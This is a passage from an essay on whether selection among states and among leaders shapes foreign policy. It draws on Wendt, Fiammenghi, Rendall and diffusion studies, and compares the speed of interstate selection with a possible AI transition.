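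Wendt thinks that states lived in a Hobbesian culture for much of history, that Europeans founded a Lockean one in the seventeenth century, and that Western states began to form a Kantian one late in the twentieth. He says a state might follow the rules of its culture because others force it to, because doing so serves its interests, or because it thinks the rules are right. The reason matters most when circumstances change. A government that refrains from conquest only because it fears punishment may attack once the states that would punish it are busy elsewhere. One that refrains out of self-interest will reassess whether restraint still serves its interests, and one that thinks conquest is wrong may not even consider it. During a long peace, however, all three behave alike, so outsiders cannot easily tell how durable the peace is.

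### Fiammenghi's objections

Fiammenghi (2018) borrows Wendt's title, *Anarchy is what states make of it*, and argues that the claim is either trivial or wrong. It is trivial if it means only that states can change and that their relations are social, which Fiammenghi thinks Waltz already knew. It is wrong if it means that all the states of a period share the same norms. Fiammenghi accuses Wendt of treating shared knowledge as shared norms. In May 1940, for example, the Belgian and German governments both knew that their countries were enemies. By Wendt's reasoning, Belgium had been forced into a Hobbesian culture, yet it was defending itself and had no wish to destroy anyone.

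Fiammenghi also argues from history that if a culture of rivals had governed Europe since 1648, most states should have pursued limited aims for most of that time. As counterexamples, he lists the wars of Louis XIV, the War of the Austrian Succession, the Seven Years War, the partitions of Poland, the Napoleonic Wars, colonial expansion and the two world wars. Wendt calls the wars of Napoleon and Hitler temporary regressions to the older culture. Fiammenghi replies that they were temporary only because the aggressors lost, and that both had come close to uniting Europe by force. He adds that a single country's policy could change greatly. France had modest aims in the War of the Polish Succession in the 1730s and acted as a mediator in 1739, but within a few years it was threatening the existence of another great power.

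This evidence makes Wendt's dates for his periods very hard to accept. It also supports the worry about future governments, since France's neighbours could not have predicted its policy in the 1740s from its policy in 1739.

Fiammenghi also argues that Waltz never needed to assume that all states are selfish, because competition continues unless all states, or almost all, become permanently peaceful. That is a fair defence of Waltz, but the presence of some aggressive states doesn't determine which policies succeed. Selection works against aggressive states if enough others are willing to resist conquest. Those others need not share a norm, since some may resist on principle and others from fear for themselves or their trade. Fiammenghi's criticism therefore refutes the idea of an age in which every state holds the same beliefs, but not the idea that states help to determine what competition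 favours.

### Beavers and the conditions of selection

Organisms alter the conditions that select them, a process the biologist John Odling-Smee called niche construction in 1988. A beaver that dams a stream creates a pond, which favours beavers that swim well and keep the dam in repair. Its descendants inherit the pond as well as its genes. Similarly, people who kept cattle for milk created conditions in which adults who could digest milk had more surviving children, and the ability spread.

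Lewontin had already expressed the idea in two equations in the early 1980s. The usual picture of adaptation is

d*O*/d*t* = *f*(*O*, *E*) and d*E*/d*t* = *g*(*E*)

Here *O* stands for the organisms, *E* for their environment and *t* for time. The organisms change in response to their environment, but the environment changes independently of them. Lewontin thought the second equation should be d*E*/d*t* = *g*(*O*, *E*), because organisms also change their environment. The two equations then have to be solved together, and knowing the original environment is not enough to predict which traits will be fit.

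The simplest version of the selection argument uses the first pair of equations, which treat anarchy as a fixed environment where some states do better than others. But much of a state's environment consists of other states, their weapons and their agreements. Prussia's conscript army made it dangerous for its neighbours to do without one, which changed what competition favoured in Europe. Niche construction can therefore be harmful. Selection also continues, since states badly suited to the new conditions can still fail.

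An agreement against conquest protects even states that do nothing to enforce it, just as a beaver pond shelters ducks and frogs that did not help build the dam. Each state would gain by leaving enforcement to others, but if they all did so, the protection would disappear, as the pond drains when the beavers stop repairing the dam.

### Why conquest became rare

The decline of conquest since 1945 may be the most important case of states changing the conditions they compete under, but scholars disagree about what caused it. In 1945, the United Nations Charter prohibited force against another state's territory, and the United States tested the first nuclear weapon. The United States and its allies founded NATO in 1949. These changes came too close together for the date of the decline to show which of them mattered, but the explanations make different predictions about which states should be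 safe from conquest.

Nuclear deterrence should protect states that have nuclear weapons and those that a nuclear power has promised to defend. No nuclear-armed state has lost its independence to conquest. However, well over a hundred countries have neither the weapons nor such a promise, and nearly all of them have survived. Nuclear weapons have also failed to prevent attacks on distant territory, such as Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. They can also help a conqueror. The risk of nuclear war with Russia is one reason NATO governments armed Ukraine after 2022 but did not send their own armies to fight there.

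Alliances alone cannot explain the change because states already had them before 1945. Britain and France promised to defend Poland in 1939, but Germany and the Soviet Union divided it within weeks. American alliances after 1945 were different in that they lasted for decades and the United States stationed troops in allied countries in peacetime. Fiammenghi thinks Western Europe fits Waltz's view that peace there was partly a by-product of American dominance. Russia's choice of targets also suggests that alliances matter. It invaded Ukraine, which had no ally bound to fight for it, but has not invaded the much smaller Baltic states, which belong to NATO.

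The case for a norm against conquest is strongest where neither weapons nor alliances seem to protect the weaker state. Wendt argues that the United States does not conquer the Bahamas, Australia does not conquer Vanuatu, and Nigeria does not conquer Togo because the stronger states recognize the weaker ones as sovereign and so have no interest in conquering them. Togo is a less clear example than he suggests, because it had a defence agreement with France, which sent troops there in 1986 after an attempted coup. Vanuatu is a better example. Even so, a government might leave a small neighbour alone because the neighbour has nothing worth taking.

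Fiammenghi reports a related objection by the political scientist Stephen Krasner, who argues that powerful states do not need to conquer weak ones because they have easier ways to control them. The United States, for instance, overthrew the Iraqi government in 2003 and helped set up another without annexing the country. But states already had such alternatives when annexation was common. Britain had great influence in nineteenth-century Latin America without ruling it, yet it annexed large parts of Africa and Asia in the same period, so something else must have changed to make annexation so much rarer.

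Conquest may also have become harder. Fiammenghi cites the historian Azar Gat's argument that industry, nationalism and the growth of cities made European populations harder to conquer and rule, while overseas conquest was still easy. Nationalism later spread to the colonies, which could explain why overseas conquest also declined. This account fits Altman's finding that governments still seize thinly populated places. Wendt's Lockean culture also fits that finding, because in it rivals may take each other's land while accepting each other's right to exist.

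Kuwait is a partial test of the norm against conquest because Iraq could take it easily and stood to gain a great deal of oil. Iraq overran the country in about two days in 1990, and a large coalition then drove it out. Wendt stresses that most members of the coalition had no selfish stake in Kuwait. But the United States supplied most of the force, and an Iraq that kept Kuwait would have controlled about a fifth of the world's known oil reserves. The norm made it easier to assemble a coalition, since every government could see that Iraq had broken it, but without the oil there might have been no war to expel Iraq.

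Anthropologists have faced the same difficulty in explaining war among societies without a state. In *Anarchy and Culture* (2002), the political scientist Jack Snyder uses their research to test the view that culture determines how people behave under anarchy. He concludes that neither culture nor material conditions alone can explain war, and that both have to be considered together with institutions. In one study he cites, Carol and Melvin Ember compared 186 mostly pre-industrial societies and found more war where natural disasters had unpredictably destroyed food supplies. They also found more war where parents taught children to distrust others, though this link was weaker. Fear of hunger, which is partly material, and distrust, which is partly cultural, may each increase the other.

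If interstate conquest resembles these wars, it makes little sense to ask how much of the decline is due to the norm and how much to nuclear weapons. The norm defines the offence, but punishing it takes weapons and alliances, and the governments that have them must still decide whom to protect. Changing one of these causes could therefore have a small effect in one period and a very large one in another.

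### How many states it takes

Suppose that only a coalition can stop the conqueror in the earlier example, which needs better than a three-in-four chance of success. Nine other states each decide independently whether to help the victim, and any five of them would be enough to defeat the attacker.

If each of the nine states is 20 percent likely to help, a sufficient coalition forms only 2 percent of the time, and conquest is worthwhile. It remains worthwhile if one state promises always to help, because the chance of a coalition rises to just 6 percent. If each is 70 percent likely to help, a coalition forms 90 percent of the time, and conquest is not worthwhile. One state's refusal to take part lowers the chance to 81 percent, which is still enough to make conquest a losing policy. At 40 percent, a coalition forms 27 percent of the time, barely enough to make conquest a losing policy. One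 refusal then cuts the chance to 17 percent, and conquest becomes worthwhile again.

The attacker, its weapons and the absence of a world government are the same in every case, so whether selection would favour conquest or restraint depends only on the policies of the other nine states. Wendt is therefore right that anarchy does not determine what competition favours. But an ordinary state can seldom change the outcome by itself, because its promise makes a difference only when the others are already close to the tipping point. A state as strong as the United States may count for several of the nine, which makes the protection easier to organize but dependent on one government's decisions. Real governments also watch one another, so a refusal by one may lead others to refuse.

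Governments attempted such a change before 1945. All the great powers renounced war as an instrument of national policy in the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, which the Soviet Union joined soon after the others. Japan and Italy had both signed the pact, but Japan occupied Manchuria in 1931 and Italy conquered Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Members of the League of Nations refused to recognize Japan's puppet state and imposed sanctions on Italy that left out oil. Neither conqueror gave up its gains until foreign armies drove it out during the Second World War.

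## Selection among leaders inside states

In December 1935 the British foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, and the French prime minister, Pierre Laval, secretly agreed to offer Mussolini a large part of Ethiopia. Newspapers published the plan, and the public outcry forced Hoare to resign that month. Politicians can lose office over a foreign policy that doesn't immediately endanger their own state, and they lose office far more often than states lose their independence. Selection could therefore act on foreign policy through competition for office, which may not favour the same policies as competition among states.

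### Traits that help the group but harm their bearers

Biologists came to doubt group selection, the idea that traits spread because they help groups outlast other groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains why with the example of vervet monkeys, which call out when they see a predator. The call warns the troop but draws the predator's attention to the caller. A troop with many callers may survive better than a silent one, yet within any troop the silent monkeys do best, because they hear the warnings without taking the risk. Many naturalists of the mid-twentieth century had assumed that evolution works for the good of the group, but in the 1960s George Williams and John Maynard Smith argued that such selection is usually weak. One selfish animal in a group of helpers leaves more offspring than they do, and its descendants can take over before a rival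 group replaces theirs, because animals reproduce much faster than groups.

Poultry breeders have the same problem. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* (Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues, 2023) describes how the hens that lay the most eggs also peck and even cannibalize others in their coop, so breeding from the best layers can reduce the total number of eggs. Breeders who chose the most productive coops, and bred from every hen in them, cut mortality from 68 to 9 percent within a few generations and raised laying from 91 eggs to 237. But they discarded the worst coops every generation, and nothing removes badly led states that quickly.

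Helping can still evolve if helpers mostly benefit other helpers. In the encyclopedia's example, animals interact in pairs. Two helpers have 11 offspring each, and two selfish animals have 5 each. When a selfish animal is paired with a helper, the selfish animal has 20 and the helper has none. If half the animals are helpers and they pair at random, helpers average 5.5 offspring and selfish animals 12.5. Helpers do better only if both types pair with their own kind more than about 77 percent of the time.

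The number and size of groups matter too. In a model by Traulsen and Nowak (2006), in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*, individuals reproduce inside groups, and a group that reaches a certain size can split in two. Group selection favours helping if

*b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*

Here *b* is the benefit of a helpful act, *c* is its cost to the helper, *n* is the maximum size of a group and *m* is the number of groups. With ten groups of up to ten members, the benefit must be more than twice the cost. With six groups of up to 300, it must be more than 51 times the cost. These figures don't apply directly to great powers, which don't multiply by splitting. But the model suggests that group selection is weakest when groups are few and large, as great powers are.

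### What Waltz leaves out

Rendall argues that Waltz relies on group selection in his theory without recognizing the difficulty. A state may do best when its leaders put its security first, but leaders who do so can lose office to rivals who don't. Waltz deliberately set domestic politics aside because he thought that neorealism "establishes the autonomy of international politics". Rendall objects that the theory still depends on leaders risking their careers for national security, even though Waltz scorns theories in which states risk their survival for international peace.

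The problem appears in Waltz's debate with Scott Sagan about the spread of nuclear weapons. In reply to the worry that domestic pressure could push new nuclear states into risky policies, Waltz wrote that "hardy political survivors" like Saddam Hussein would not commit suicide by using such weapons. Rendall answers that political survivors will adopt risky policies if they need them to keep support at home. Saddam's career supports Rendall's argument. He invaded Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990, with terrible results for Iraq both times, and stayed in power until an American invasion in 2003. Waltz may still be right about nuclear war, because retaliation would probably kill the ruler, but few foreign policy decisions threaten leaders so directly.

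### Competition for office

Rendall instead proposes a model of multilevel selection, in which competition among states favours traits that increase a state's influence, while competition within states favours whatever keeps leaders in power. Either process can prevail. According to research on firms that Rendall cites, employees are likely to be loyal and hard-working where competition often destroys firms, and lazy and self-interested where it rarely does.

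In the Price equation, domestic selection is part of transmission because it happens within states. Suppose two states have equal influence, and 80 percent of the politicians in one and 40 percent in the other favour expansion. The more expansionist state then gains a tenth in influence and the other loses a tenth. If nothing else changed, the average share of expansionists, weighted by influence, would rise from 60 to 62 percent. But if elections in the same period reduce their share by five points in each state, the average falls to 57 percent, so expansionists become less common even though competition among states favoured them.

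Domestic selection can also act more often than selection among states. A country might change its leader every five years, whereas each great power has lost its rank about once every three hundred years.

Rendall takes an early example from Thucydides' history of the Peloponnesian War. Under Pericles, patriotism and a belief in empire helped Athens expand. After his death, politicians pursued private ambitions that advanced their careers but weakened the city. By 413 BC the general Nicias had failed to take Syracuse, and his fellow commander Demosthenes wanted to leave Sicily. Nicias refused at first. He expected the Athenians to condemn him unjustly if he came home, and said he would rather die at the hands of the enemy. His fear was reasonable, since eleven years earlier Athens had exiled two generals and fined a third for leaving Sicily without a victory. The delay helped the Syracusans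 trap and destroy the whole force.

Nicias knowingly put his own fate before the army's, but selection would not require such calculation. Athenian politicians might sincerely have believed in the policies they proposed, and those whose beliefs pleased the assembly would have risen anyway. Rendall considers this an advantage of his model, because it leaves room for leaders who act from conviction.

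Rendall's main modern example is nationalism. It had strengthened France, but other European monarchs distrusted it because it threatened their right to rule, and they removed or sidelined politicians who tried to use it. Prussia fits this account well. Its king accepted the benefits of nationalism when another state threatened him, and became more worried about its dangers at home once he was safe. In 1813, after Napoleon's army had retreated from Russia, he called on his people to fight and created a citizen militia. By 1819 the danger had passed, and he was bringing the militia under the regular army's control. Hermann von Boyen, the war minister who had championed the militia, resigned that year.

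By the late nineteenth century, liberalism had spread and governments had discovered how to use national feeling to their advantage. Nationalism then helped politicians at home as well as states abroad, and Rendall connects the resulting competition for influence with the two world wars. The timing is plausible, but governments that discovered nationalism could be useful were learning, which is different from selection. To show that selection also occurred, a historian would need evidence that nationalist politicians replaced others, not just that existing leaders changed their speeches.

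### Democracy and worker-managed firms

Rendall thinks democracy makes competition for office favour security. Most people would rather keep what they have, and in a democracy the citizens who would pay for a war in lives and taxes can vote against the leader who wants it. Voters may still accept wars against weak enemies and wars they believe necessary for security, so politicians have to present a war as defensive. Rendall adds that open debate makes nationalist myths easier to challenge, and that liberal societies value making money above military glory. The argument about voters assumes that rulers depend on their citizens, which AI could make less true.

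He sees support for this view in western and central Europe, where the end of the Cold War did not bring the intense rivalry that Mearsheimer predicted in 1990. American troops and the NATO alliance could also explain this peace, which weakens the European case as evidence for the effect of democracy.

Rendall compares democracies with firms that their workers own and manage to explain why democracies that pass up opportunities to expand need not lose influence to states that take them. These workers have both their jobs and their savings at stake, so they have reason to care more about the firm's survival than about maximizing profit. Some evidence suggests that such firms do give higher priority to preserving jobs. They are rare, apparently because people seldom start them, not because they fail more often or produce less. The economist Gregory Dow, whom Rendall quotes, observes that they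 often survive for decades against capitalist rivals without maximizing profit, although the socialist Rosa Luxemburg had argued that competition would force them to exploit workers as other firms did or go broke. Dow thinks they likely survive because they are more productive. Workers who share the earnings have a motive to work hard and to see that their colleagues do too, so the firm needs fewer supervisors.

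Rendall believes Western democracies survived the Cold War for similar reasons. The Soviet Union competed harder, but its economy was smaller and less productive.

The comparison undermines the claim that only maximizers survive, but it may overstate how well both democracies and worker-managed firms survive. Dow limits his explanation to industries in which both kinds of firm exist, and people may have founded worker-managed firms mainly where they had a good chance of lasting. In the Cold War, the United States, whose ideology Rendall himself considers expansionist, did more than any other democracy to contain the Soviet Union. Western Europe and Japan could concentrate on their own security partly because the United States protected them. If productivity adds so much to a state's influence, competition among states may favour rich states more than expansionist ones, which would weaken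 the other half of Rendall's model.

### What wars do to leaders

Domestic selection can affect war and peace only if a leader's choices about war affect his chances of keeping office. Chiozza and Goemans (2004), in *International Conflict and the Tenure of Leaders*, noted that many new theories assumed leaders act to stay in power, although researchers knew remarkably little about what determines how long leaders last. In a later book, *Leaders and International Conflict*, they argued that a leader's incentive to enter a conflict depends on how he expects to lose office. A leader who expects to leave through an election has much to lose and little to gain from a conflict, while one who fears a coup or revolution has little to lose, and a conflict may save him. They tested this argument against more than eighty years of international conflict and the history of Central American leaders from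 1848 to 1918.

This supports Rendall's view that elections encourage caution. It also suggests that counting democracies and autocracies is too crude, because a secure autocrat may have no more reason to fight than an elected president. Rendall himself cites research that found so-called rogue states are not especially aggressive, although their rulers face few constraints at home.

Violence can also determine who holds office. In May 1932 young Japanese naval officers murdered the prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, a few months after the army had overrun Manchuria. Civilian parties did not lead another Japanese government until after the Second World War. Political competition thus favoured expansion, which was leading Japan towards defeat.

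Croco (2011), in *The Decider's Dilemma*, calls leaders culpable if they were in office when a war began, or if they took over during it and had a political connection to a culpable predecessor. In *Peace at What Price?* she finds that culpable leaders who fail to win are significantly more likely to be punished at home than other leaders who fail. Culpable leaders are also more likely to win, either because they fight harder to avoid punishment or because leaders tend to start wars they expect to win. Prorok found that in civil wars between 1980 and 2010, culpable leaders on both sides were less likely to make concessions or end the war, and their wars were more likely to end in an extreme outcome. Nicias had argued against the Sicilian expedition, but he commanded it and expected to be blamed for its failure, and he too kept fighting until it ended in catastrophe.

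Leaders do not always lose office after a defeat or keep it after a victory. Egypt lost the Sinai Peninsula to Israel in 1967, but President Nasser withdrew his resignation after huge crowds demanded that he stay, and he governed until he died in 1970. George H. W. Bush won the Gulf War in 1991 but lost the next year's election during a weak economic recovery. In *War outcomes and leader tenure*, Croco and Weeks (2016) report that scholars disagree about whether war outcomes affect the tenure of democratic leaders more than that of autocrats. They attribute the disagreement partly to earlier studies that ignored whether leaders were responsible for the war and whether institutions made them easier to remove.

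Scholars also dispute whether democracy explains why states now die so rarely. Fazal doubts it, partly because the number of enduring rivalries rose by about 35 percent after 1945. Rendall answers that the number of states grew much more. If it tripled, the number of possible pairs of rivals rose about ninefold, although most are too far apart to quarrel. Rivalry has therefore become less common relative to the number of states, and it is very rare between democracies. Nuclear weapons and the norm against conquest could also have contributed to this.

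### Whether the model predicts what states do

Rendall's model can explain almost any foreign policy after the fact. It can explain a great power's expansion by competition among states and its restraint by domestic competition. It also allows for democracies starting wars when the enemy is weak or when voters think they are in danger. Either exception could cover the United States, which invaded Iraq in 2003 and re-elected the president responsible the following year.

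Biologists face a similar difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the newer theory of group selection is mathematically equivalent, in most if not all cases, to kin selection, the theory that explains why animals help their relatives. As with the Price equation, dividing a change between levels does not by itself show what caused it.

The model can make predictions only if researchers specify in advance who can remove a leader, what those people want, and how dangerous the state's surroundings are. It would then predict, for example, that a country becomes less willing to expand after its voters gain real control over who governs. Researchers would also have to check whether policy changes when leaders are replaced. Most of the evidence on how long leaders stay in office concerns leaders who anticipate punishment, so it supports theories in which politicians calculate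 the consequences of their actions at least as well as it supports selection.

Changing the leader does not always change the policy. Anthony Eden, a well-known supporter of the League of Nations, succeeded Hoare, but the sanctions on Italy still left out oil. In May 1940, Winston Churchill replaced Neville Chamberlain as prime minister after British forces failed in Norway. The other leading candidate had been Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary. Later that month, as France was collapsing, Halifax wanted to explore peace terms through Italy, while Churchill insisted on fighting on. But in this case, even under extreme external danger, British policy may have depended on which of them became prime minister.

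Most states face much less danger than Britain did then, so their leaders have more freedom to follow policies that help them at home. Because selection among states is generally weak, a state's conduct may depend more on who can win office than on what succeeds under anarchy. A realist could reply that international competition still selects quickly by removing leaders instead of states. Argentina's military ruler Leopoldo Galtieri fell from power within days of losing the Falklands War in 1982, but his country remained independent. However, Croco's findings suggest that defeat is most dangerous for leaders responsible for the war. Leaders can avoid that risk by staying out of wars they might lose, so the risk favours caution more clearly than it favours the pursuit of power.

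## How fast interstate selection works compared with an AI transition

Defeat in the Falklands War forced Galtieri from office within days, but competition among states takes much longer to change which kind of state dominates. Advanced AI may spread through economies and armies within a few decades, or even one. If selection needs centuries, it will have little influence on how states behave while AI is spreading.

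### How long a change in shares takes

Suppose states of two types divide the world's output between them, and one type's output grows faster than the other's by a constant *s* per year, as a continuous rate. After *t* years, the ratio of the faster type's share to the slower type's has grown by a factor of e^(*st*). A rise from 10 to 90 percent of world output takes that ratio from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold increase, and the natural logarithm of 81 is about 4.4. The number of years required is therefore

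*t* = 4.4/*s*

The rise takes 220 years with a lead of 2 percentage points a year (*s* = 0.02) and 15 years with a lead of 30 points.

No state has to disappear, or even shrink, for this to happen. If the slower type grows by 2 percent a year and the faster type by 4, the slower type's output is about 80 times as large after 220 years, even though its share has fallen from 90 percent to 10. The formula fits Waltz's reply that the fortunes of great powers rise and fall, because it measures rank rather than survival. It also assumes that output brings influence, which is only roughly true. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that North Korea's nuclear weapons and artillery give it much more political influence than its small economy would suggest.

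States have rarely grown much faster than the rest of the world. Assadi says that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 percent to about 15 percent. If that took 150 years, Britain's economy grew on average about 1.9 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world's. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimates a smaller rise, from roughly 3 percent in 1700 to 9 percent in 1870, which implies a lead of only 0.7 points a year. China's recent lead was much larger, at roughly 5.5 points a year, as its share of world output, adjusted for differences in prices, rose from about 2 percent in 1980 to about 19 percent in 2023.

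| Lead per year | Time from 10 to 90 percent | Where a lead of this size has occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points | about 630 years | Britain, 1700–1870, on Maddison's figures |
| 2 points | 220 years | Britain, on Assadi's figures |
| 5.5 points | 80 years | China, 1980–2023 |
| 30 points | 15 years | No large economy over a long period |

Even China's lead in growth is weak evidence that selection can work in 80 years. China grew quickly partly because it started poor and could adopt methods that richer countries had already developed, and that kind of lead shrinks as a country catches up.

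### How quickly groups die out

Selection through the death of groups seems to be slower still. In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995), Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used anthropologists' accounts to measure how often groups died out in New Guinea, where many small societies had fought one another until recently. Depending on the region, between 1.6 and 31.3 percent of groups died out in each generation, though most of their members survived and went to live with relatives or allies elsewhere. Soltis and his co-authors estimated that selection among groups would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread a single useful trait.

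The share formula gives times of the same order. This calculation assumes that a generation lasts 25 years, that groups without the trait die out at the measured rate while groups with it never do, and that surviving groups fill the empty places in proportion to their numbers. At the highest measured extinction rate, groups with the trait have a lead of 1.5 percentage points a year, and the trait spreads from 10 to 90 percent of groups in about 290 years. At the lowest rate, the same spread takes about 6,800 years.

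For states between 1816 and 1945, the same calculation gives about 880 years using the death rate from Fazal's list and about 310 years using the rate from Griffiths and Butcher's. Both figures understate how long selection would take, because they rest on the assumption that states with the right trait never die, when in fact many states died because of their location.

### How quickly countries copy

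Copying can follow the same curve as selection. As Fink, Menéndez and Raffo explain in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, economists have fitted S-shaped curves to the spread of inventions since 1957, when Zvi Griliches studied hybrid corn in the American Midwest. If *Y* is the share of farmers who have adopted the seed and everyone eventually does so, the curve is

*Y* = 1/(1 + e^(−(*a* + *bt*)))

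Here *b* is the speed of adoption and *a* sets the date at which half the farmers have adopted. The rise from 10 to 90 percent takes 4.4/*b* years, the same time it would take if farms with the new seed were growing and replacing the others. A historian who has only the curve therefore cannot tell whether farmers switched to the new seed or farms that already used it replaced the rest.

The delay before a technology reaches a country has become much shorter. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them 45 years after their invention on average, with shorter delays for newer ones. Fink and colleagues extended this kind of analysis to 31 technologies in 139 countries and estimated an average delay of 41 years. The delay was 119 years for steam and motor ships, 49 for electricity, 14 for personal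 computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks.

For a technology invented in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, the trend over the whole period implies a typical lag of about 8 years, while the trend since 1990 implies less than 2. But the later trend rests on three generations of mobile network, whose spread is measured by how many people live within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it. Some recent technologies have also spread slowly. Solar power, which dates from 1954, took 56 years, and electric cars, which date from 1973, took 37. AI may spread quickly, like mobile networks, where it needs only software, and slowly, like solar power, where it needs new power stations and factories.

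Countries that have adopted the same technology can differ widely in how much they use it. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted about half as intensively as advanced economies do. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the spread of technologies does not follow the usual S-shaped curve when the measure includes intensity of use. For a typical technology, the gap in use between countries narrowed by about 4 percent a year, a rate that would halve it in about 17 years. The gap narrowed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones.

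### Electricity in the armed forces

Military use of a technology can lag far behind its arrival. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) studies this lag in the case of electricity, which it calls a general-purpose technology. Such a technology keeps improving, has varied uses in many industries, and becomes much more valuable as people redesign other things around it. Steam power and computers also qualify, but submarines do not because they have few uses outside war.

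American factories show why such technologies take time. Replacing a central steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came after owners rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor. Electric motors supplied slightly under 5 percent of the installed power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 percent in 1919. At that pace, the share formula implies that a technology would go from 10 to 90 percent in about 28 years. Yet the first industrial dynamo dated from the 1870s, and electricity did not greatly raise manufacturing productivity until the 1920s.

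Armed forces were also slow to adopt radio. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had wireless telegraphy by 1900 and a patchy worldwide radio network by 1914. Germany did not fully equip its air force with radios until 1938. The United States Navy could have used radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, partly because senior officers thought orders from land would threaten their authority at sea.

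Few people could tell in advance which military uses of electricity would matter. Bradley Fiske, an inventor and American naval officer who did more than most to bring electricity into warships, wrote in 1904 that radio had no military use. Popular writers expected rays that would destroy armies. This uncertainty limits both selection and copying early in a transition, because a government cannot copy a practice that nobody has recognized as useful, and a practice cannot help any state win a war until someone tries it.

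Electricity also affected the balance of power unevenly. At Tannenberg in August 1914, Germany defeated Russia and took about 100,000 prisoners, partly because the Russian army had little signalling equipment and few people who could encrypt radio messages. The army had tried for decades to promote electrical technology, but Russia had no leading electrical companies of its own and imported critical parts. Russia came much closer to matching Britain in submarines, which depended less on a broad civilian industry. Ding and Dafoe conclude that a general-purpose technology favours countries whose civilian economies already use it widely. In their account, the trait that competition favours is an industry with many engineers, and willingness to attack plays no part.

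Their evidence comes from one technology, electricity, and one main comparison between countries. They acknowledge that AI differs from electricity and that adoption may have become faster since then. They date the current wave of AI to the early 2010s. If it follows electricity's timetable, its main military effects could take until around the 2050s.

### AI's capabilities and its use

AI models have improved much faster than that timetable might suggest. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model can complete half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*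 (May 2026), for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time.

Both estimates have limits. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth, and says its present tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. At least one model had reached that level by spring 2026. The tasks are also mostly in software, where a computer can check the answer. The share formula cannot use a doubling time for task length, because doubling the length of task a model can do does not double the output of the country that owns it.

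Use has grown more slowly. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months on an unchanged Census Bureau survey question, according to figures in the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. If adoption followed an S-shaped curve at that speed, it would take about 12 years to go from 10 to 90 percent. That is less than half the time electric motors would have taken in American factories at their 1899–1919 pace. The survey counts a firm as a user even if it only drafts advertisements with a chatbot, so it probably measures whether firms have started using AI better than how much work AI does for them.

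Armed forces publish nothing comparable. In December 2025 the US Defense Department opened a site that offered commercial AI models to about three million military, civilian and contract staff. This shows how quickly an organization can now distribute software, but not how far its staff have adopted it. Ding and Dafoe would not count a military's purchase of a single dynamo as successful adoption of electricity. The same standard would exclude a chatbot that officers can open but that has not changed how they plan or supply a campaign. Small drones in Ukraine are better evidence of rapid military change, although advanced AI accounts for little of it.

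### A short transition and a long one

On the fast view, AI will soon accelerate research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. According to the paper, humanity's research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total cognitive work that AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast. AI's growth makes little difference now because AI contributes a small part of the total, but once its contribution rivals the human one, total research effort will grow at something like AI's rate. In February 2025 the median forecaster on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first general AI system by mid-2030. By late July 2026 the date had moved to October 2032.

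On the slow view, the same systems will take decades to arrive or to matter. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) when AI would outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is a demanding standard. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, assuming such AI arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its experts underestimate progress. But the transition could be slow even if models improve quickly. Electricity was well understood for decades before factories and navies had reorganized around it, and even *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts slower progress in fields that need expensive experiments.

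For one type of state to go from 10 to 90 percent of world output during a ten-year transition, its economy would have to grow 44 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world's. The lead would have to be 18 points for a 25-year transition and 9 points for a 50-year one. All of these exceed the lead that China sustained for four decades. Selection at past rates could therefore change shares noticeably, but it would not produce a shift this large even in 50 years.

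### When conditions change before a trait has spread

In biology, a selective sweep is the spread of a useful gene through a whole population. Assadi argues that rapid technological change prevents such sweeps among institutions, because a practice that is useful at one level of technology may be useless at the next. Assadi cites the complaint that generals always fight the last war, which makes sense as a criticism only if the next war will be different.

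Faster technological change weakens selection among states unless it also widens the gaps between their growth rates. Suppose that one way of organizing an economy makes states grow 2 percentage points a year faster than the rest for thirty years, until a new technology makes them grow 2 points slower. If these states start with 10 percent of world output, their share rises to about 17 percent, then falls back to 10 over the next thirty years. If technology changes ten times as fast, so that the advantage reverses every three years, their share never reaches 11 percent.

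The spread of farming shows what selection can do when conditions last. According to Assadi, farmers could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers could, and they eventually drove hunter-gatherers out or forced them to farm. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease, so most people, given the choice, would probably have rejected farming. This shift is a strong example of competition producing an outcome that nobody intended, but it took thousands of years, during which the basic technology of growing food changed little.

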